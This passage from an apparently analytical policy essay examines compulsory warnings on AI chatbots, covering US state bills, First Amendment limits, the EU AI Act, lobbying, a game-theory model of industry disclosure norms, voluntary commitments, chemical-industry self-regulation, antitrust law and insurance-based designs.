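ChatGPT already carries such a notice, yet trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. The notice would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, but a company that got the display wrong for a million users would have faced a fine of $1 billion. One trade group, CCIA (2026), asked for a veto because the bill didn't define "conspicuously", didn't suit voice-only products, and would add to the repeated alerts that people learn to ignore. CCIA also objected to the words "consistently" and "inappropriate", which lawmakers had removed before they passed the bill. The mistake is understandable,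 because the summary on the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) page still contained "consistently".

Hochul objected that the bill covered every system "regardless of context", including those that produce art and fiction. Vanel hopes to agree on a new version with her in 2027. ChatGPT's users lost nothing by the veto, because its footer already includes everything the bill would have required. The bill would have helped Grok's users a little, since Campbell reports that Grok's warning is in its terms and not on the screen where people type.

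Washington dropped a more useful requirement from its companion chatbot bill. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, would have required operators to tell anyone seeking medical advice that the chatbot was not a health care professional and should not be used for such advice. The notice section of a later version, *2225 S.E*, requires only a notice that the chatbot is AI. The earlier draft would have restored the kind of medical disclaimer that most models have stopped giving, though only for companion chatbots.

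Several states have instead restricted what chatbots may claim. Colorado, for example, limits claims to be a doctor, dietitian or lawyer. This stops a chatbot from falsely claiming qualifications, but the chatbot can comply by not mentioning qualifications at all.

A New York bill, A9317, would require a fuller warning about harm. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the bill requires a visible notice of chatbots' emotional and psychological risks in every language the chatbot uses. It went to committee in January 2026.

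### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment limits laws that make companies speak as well as laws that silence them. The main test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under it, a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the rule reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. If the statement is disputed, the state usually must meet a harder test by showing that the rule directly advances an important interest without burdening more speech than necessary.

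An AI notice passes easily, since nobody disputes that ChatGPT is an AI. An error warning should usually pass too, since OpenAI can hardly call "ChatGPT can make mistakes" controversial when it displays those words itself. Governor Hochul, whom Netflix and the Motion Picture Association lobbied on the bill, has a point about fiction that has some merit, because a story can't be inaccurate in the ordinary sense. Limiting the bill to products that answer factual questions would avoid most of that problem.

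CCIA goes further and argues that courts allow compulsory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible". This overstates the rule. *Zauderer* did not involve science, and in 2009 a federal appeals court let New York City require calorie counts on chain restaurants' menus. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that a federal court has also upheld New York's rule that stores must disclose when an algorithm used a customer's personal data to set a price. That ruling is under appeal.

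Harm warnings are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. JCOTS notes that the evidence linking chatbots to emotional harm is still mostly correlational, so a company could argue that it is controversial to warn that its product damages mental health. Courts have accepted this kind of argument before. In 2023, a federal appeals court blocked a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators disagreed with the agency behind the claim. In March 2024, the Fifth Circuit blocked health warnings that Texas wanted on pornography sites, where the claimed harms were disputed. That month it also upheld the FDA's picture warnings for cigarette packs, where the harms were well established.

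NetChoice, another technology trade group, opposed New York's error warning on free-speech grounds and has argued against social media warnings on the grounds that the harm is disputed. MediaPost's *Tech Group Fights Colorado Law Mandating Social Media Warnings* describes NetChoice's challenge to a Colorado law that would have required notices to minors every 30 minutes. NetChoice compared the notices to making the Wall Street Journal tell its readers to stop reading. A federal judge blocked the requirement in November 2025, before it took effect. The reminder to take a break that California requires every three hours could face the same objection.

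The law alone doesn't explain Hochul's veto. NetChoice had also asked her to reject warning labels for social media, arguing that nobody had proved the harm. She signed that bill in December 2025, although its warning is easier to dispute than a statement that a chatbot's output "may be inaccurate".

Vague harm warnings such as "May not be suitable for some minors" are easier to defend because they assert so little that they would be hard to prove false. But a measured failure rate is also factual, and far more informative. If a state required every company to run the same test and display the score, the disclosure would resemble a calorie count. Companies could still dispute whether the test was fair, so the state would have to choose it carefully.

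### The European Union's AI Act

The EU requires companies to give a bare notice for some AI products and something close to a specific warning for others. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article does not require companies to tell users that a chatbot's answers may be false.

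Article 13 imposes a fuller duty on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The makers must supply instructions that give the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or basic rights, and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Like the label on a prescription drug, these instructions go mainly to professionals. A bank would learn how often its loan system errs, but a customer who asks ChatGPT whether to take the loan would get no such figure, because a general chatbot isn't normally classed as high-risk.

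These duties were set to start on August 2, 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### How companies shape the bills

Companies have paid less attention to the wording of AI notices than to who must give them and who can sue. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's law but differed from it in ways that helped companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have let Google and Meta avoid the rules for some popular products. The bills limited users' ability to sue, in the strictest cases by letting only the attorney general enforce the rules. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor.

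Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. It didn't respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in writing the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The group objected to Hawaii's provisions on minors, which it believed could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on how people use their products.

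The similarities suggest coordination but don't prove that Google wrote the bills, since legislators often copy one another. Companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Hawaii's final law is the only one of the twelve that Tobey and colleagues describe as having no exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

The companies' priorities make sense if a notice costs much less than a lawsuit. A company can add "you are talking to an AI" in an afternoon and lose hardly any customers. Under California's law, 10,000 injured users with one violation each could recover at least $10 million.

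### The case against compulsory labels

The fullest argument against these mandates is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the technology think tank ITIF. Ambrose argues that warning labels let legislators show concern without protecting anybody, because most people ignore them and children may not understand them. Ambrose expects chatbot notices to become like website cookie banners, which people dismiss without reading, and to cost companies money without helping users.

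Ambrose also rejects the comparison with cigarettes. Every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, but chatbots differ, so one label for all of them would mislead. Ambrose would rather have better parental controls, lessons in spotting false information, more research, and a setting on a child's phone that tells apps the user is a minor.

The trials of ChatGPT's footer support much of this, and Ambrose's argument is strong against a notice that never changes but weaker against specific warnings. If chatbots differ, users would learn something from a label with each one's own failure rate that they can't learn from a common label. Ambrose also favors some compulsory messages, including crisis referrals and labels on paid content in a chatbot's answers, both of which appear only when they apply.

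Ambrose would leave the choice about flattery to parents and users, and cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer flattering models even when the advice is bad. That finding is a fair reason to doubt that a ban would be popular, but also to doubt that competition will solve the problem, because a company that reduced flattery could lose customers to one that didn't.

### New Jersey's alternative

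A New Jersey bill, A5607, would rely more on liability than on notices. Giella (2026) explains in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill would treat chatbots as products and give companies a duty to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user". A company could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, and so could a business that offered customers a chatbot built on someone else's model. A5607 is based on a model bill written by the advocacy groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. A committee approved it on October 19, 2026, by five votes to one with one abstention, and it was still before a second committee in mid-November.

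The bill's supporters argue that chatbots are causing serious harm with almost no regulation, and that an injured person needs a clear answer about who is responsible. Users would no longer have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product or that its maker was careless, two of the obstacles in the American court cases. The bill also suits a product that changes every few months, because the company would have its own reason to find out which questions the next model will get wrong, and legislators wouldn't need to predict them.

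The objections are serious too. Because people decide what to do with a chatbot's answer, it will often be hard to tell what caused an injury. A travel company could have to pay for a fault it had no way to find. Ambrose warns that broad duties to prevent harm lead services to overcorrect, which could make it harder for teenagers to get help with suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. A company might also stop its chatbot from answering any medical questions in New Jersey, including those it usually gets right. A second New Jersey bill, A5090, is meant to limit this reaction by giving companies a defense if they made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm.

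Under ordinary failure-to-warn law, a notice can help a company in court even if no user reads it. If A5607 removed reasonable care as a defense, a notice would save the company money mainly by preventing injuries, so the company would have a reason to test which wording works.

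## Whether companies can hold each other to disclosure

A company that warns alone may lose customers to a silent rival whose chatbot is no safer. If both warned, neither would have that advantage. Rivals might gain from a collective disclosure norm, an agreed rule, legally binding or not, about what companies reveal. But the norm would be hard to keep, because each company does best if the others warn and it doesn't.

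### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies decide every few months whether to give users specific warnings. The table shows what one of them earns in each case, in invented units.

| | Rival warns | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company warns | 8 | 4 |
| Company stays silent | 11 | 6 |

Each company earns more if both warn than if both stay silent, because people trust chatbots more and fewer failures turn into scandals. But given its rival's choice, each company earns more by staying silent, making 11 instead of 8 if the rival warns and 6 instead of 4 if the rival doesn't. If the companies make this choice only once, both stay silent and earn 6 each.

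Repetition can change the result. Suppose each company warns for as long as the other does, but stops for good once it catches the other staying silent. A company that breaks the agreement gains 3 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. If it values a unit of profit in the next round at d units now, the later losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) today. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if

2d / (1 − d) ≥ 3, or d ≥ 0.6

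This assumes that the rival always notices. If it notices a breach with probability p in each round, the expected loss is only p times as large, and the condition becomes

d ≥ 3 / (3 + 2p)

When the rival notices one breach in four, d has to be at least 0.86.

A fast-moving market lowers d, because a company cares less about future rounds if it may have lost its lead by then. Suppose the delay alone reduces next round's profit to 0.95 of its value, and there is a 30% chance that the market will have changed too much for the agreement to matter. Then d is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The agreement survives if the rival notices every breach, but not if it notices only one in four.

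A company that breaks a promise to warn users can easily hide it. It can keep its notice but make the wording vaguer, test its chatbot on easier questions or stop testing altogether, and its rival may take months to realize.

An audit helps by raising p, while a fine makes a breach less profitable. If the rival or an auditor notices one breach in four, a fine of more than 12 costs a silent company more than 3 per round on average, and warning becomes the better choice even for a company that ignores the future. A fine is also better for users than retaliation, because in this game a company retaliates by withdrawing its own warnings.

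All of this depends on companies earning more when everybody warns. If joint warnings scared people away from chatbots, so that each company earned 5 instead of 8, the companies would earn more by agreeing not to warn, as cigarette makers did when they jointly reassured smokers.

### What AI companies promised governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest,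 at 13%.

All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. At least 11 had reported significant limitations of their own model rather than of AI in general. OpenAI had not, despite its high overall score.

These scores cover only public evidence, so some companies may have done more than they published. Two researchers scored every item independently and disagreed on almost a quarter of them, partly because the commitments were so vague. A rival would have the same trouble deciding whether a company had broken a commitment.

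At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by others to make 20, signed a second set of commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Eight of the 20 had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the other 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, which may be natural in a young field, but many commitments were also too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

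| Promise | Companies that kept it | Who is likely to see the information |
|---|---|---|
| Report the model's limitations (2023) | At least 11 of 16 | People who read technical reports |
| Help citizens understand the technology and its limitations (2023) | 0 of 16 | The public |
| Publish a framework for severe risks (2024) | 12 of 20 | Researchers and regulators |

Some breaches are easy to see. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an experimental version, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. Both companies could argue that they had kept their promises, since the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones. Critics noticed the missing documents at once, but this had little effect because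 no one could fine either company, and there is no sign that rivals stopped publishing their own cards in response.

### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest-running measure of what AI companies disclose, scores them on 100 items. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

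Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the items, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, got only 14 points each. Without the four new companies, the 2025 average would be about 49.

But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training. It left these figures out in 2025, although its overall score was still among the three highest. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Anthropic's fell by 5 and Google's by 6, and the new items could easily explain these smaller drops.

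Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for leading AI developers, and all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, as we would expect if business customers demand more information than consumers do.

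Little of this disclosure reaches users. A company can raise its score by publishing its electricity use or the sources of its training data. The first two editions covered whether a company described its model's risks in terms laypeople could understand, but the 2025 list has no item for that or for whether users see a warning.

The White House scores have the same gap, because a company could keep its promise to report limitations without changing anything on the screen where people type. Anthropic earned full marks for public reporting, yet eleven months after it signed, the notice under Claude's text box was seven words long.

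### Responsible Care

Chemical companies have tried for much longer to hold one another to a standard. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In American polls, the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one hurt them all. The share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

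In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a program called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 member companies to join. They had to follow more than 100 management practices, on matters such as reducing pollution and preparing neighbors for emergencies. But each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association had not expelled any member for falling short, and one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

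King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the companies' reported emissions weighted by toxicity. The companies that joined polluted more than average for their part of the industry. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that companies outside the program had also made.

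The finding that members improved more slowly is the weaker of the two. It was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The program may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

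King and Lenox argue that a shared code can hide bad companies by making them look the same as good ones. After an accident, a company can also cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. If AI companies jointly promised to display "AI can make mistakes", customers couldn't use the notice to tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one, and a company could tell a court that its warning met the industry standard.

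American nuclear operators have a better record. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants, and a government regulator can close them. The institute twice showed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered one shutdown. There are also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they competed less, so they had less to gain by cheating. AI has few leading developers too, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can shut down a chatbot over its maker's failure to warn users.

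### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox concluded that such programs may need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties. The chemical industry did bring in outsiders. A spokesman told Duke's student newspaper that by 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security program with independent checks (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed outside certification.

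Certification doesn't seem to have made much difference. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. King is more optimistic in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal report that says his research with Lenox helped the program achieve its promise.

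One likely reason for these results is that certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system rather than how much it polluted. A chatbot auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a travel company has a policy on warnings without checking whether its chatbot gets refund rules right.

Another possible reason is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to industrial plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully than auditors the plants had hired, and the plants they audited polluted less. However, a regulator could punish those plants, and a voluntary agreement among AI companies would lack such a regulator.

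### What competition law allows

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, even ones with good motives. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

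On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the case rests largely on public statements. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers allege that this agreement to slow down was illegal and would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

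Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, but the idea has had little support in Washington. Earlier in the year, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

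Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but they welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber quotes only a handful of unnamed experts from its own panel, so their views may not represent the profession. It had also asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is much harder to defend than disclosure.

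An agreement between companies to disclose their products' failure modes usually helps competition because it gives customers information they can use to compare products, whereas an agreement to restrict output gives customers less. But a disclosure agreement could still harm competition if the companies agree on a notice and also agree that nobody will disclose more than the notice does.

| Agreement among AI companies | Effect on customers | Likely legal risk |
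|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the same test and publishes the result | They can compare products | Low |
| Companies tell one another about jailbreaks | Faster fixes | Low, if they don't also discuss prices or release plans |
| Nobody gives a more detailed warning than the shared notice | They lose information | High |
| Nobody releases a stronger model before an agreed date | They wait longer for better products | High |

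Companies may hesitate to act on even a lawful agreement if they can't predict how a court will judge it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that this uncertainty could deter joint testing and information sharing. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, counters in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The antitrust agencies could resolve much of the uncertainty without Congress. They are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, has asked them to protect the sharing of AI safety information.

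Antitrust law also makes it harder for an industry to enforce a disclosure norm on its own companies. King and Lenox point out that it often restricts how far a trade association can punish its members. Fines from regulators and higher premiums from insurers mostly avoid this problem because a company's rivals don't impose them.

### Designs that might last

A disclosure norm needs some way to expose silence and some way to make it costly. The table compares four possible designs.

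| Design | How silence comes to light | What silence costs |
|---|---|---|
| A common test run by outsiders | The tester publishes every company's result | Sales to business customers |
| A shared label | Users see a blank or an old date | The trust of customers who notice |
| Insurers' conditions | The insurer checks before renewing the policy | A higher premium, or no cover |
| Legal protection for candid reports | It doesn't, without one of the other designs | The protection itself |

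A common test raises p the most because it doesn't depend on any company's honesty. Gray Swan already tests agents this way without asking companies to agree to anything. An agreement could give an outside tester things it lacks, such as anonymized samples of real conversations. To avoid the weaknesses of Responsible Care, the tester should measure failures directly, and the companies should pay into a common fund rather than hire the tester individually.

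Companies could show users the results on a shared label. For example, a travel chatbot's label might read "Refund rules: wrong in 12 answers out of 100. Tested November 3." Companies would have to agree on the categories, and the company with the worst results would push for vague ones. An outside body could choose the categories instead and publish the result for a company that refused to display the label.

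Insurance can encourage disclosure without any agreement between rivals. In a hypothetical example, an insurer charges a travel company $50,000 a year to cover claims over its chatbot, but only $35,000 if the company posts specific warnings and retests the chatbot every month. If the warnings and tests cost the company $10,000 a year, including lost sales, it saves $5,000 whatever its competitors do. The travel company would then have a reason to demand failure rates from the firm that built the model.

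Insurers may not want this role yet, because they have little data for setting prices. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have included optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The largest AI companies may also prefer to bear ordinary losses themselves. Insurers also have little reason to require warnings about small losses that nobody sues over.

Legal protection would address companies' fear that plaintiffs will quote their warnings against them. Congress passed a law offering similar protection in 1998, when many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have failed when 2000 began. The law generally stopped plaintiffs from using a company's statement about its readiness to prove that the statement was true. It also temporarily exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information to prevent failures, but kept price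 fixing and boycotts illegal.

If OpenAI warned that ChatGPT misreads blood tests, a similar law for chatbots would stop a patient from using that warning as proof of the flaw. The patient could still demand OpenAI's test results and prove the injury in other ways. But the 1998 law dealt with a problem that had an end date. Chatbot failures have none, and permanent protection could become as generous to companies as the cigarette label was. Congress could reduce that danger by protecting only specific, dated warnings shown to users as well as researchers, so a warning that appeared only in a system card would not qualify.
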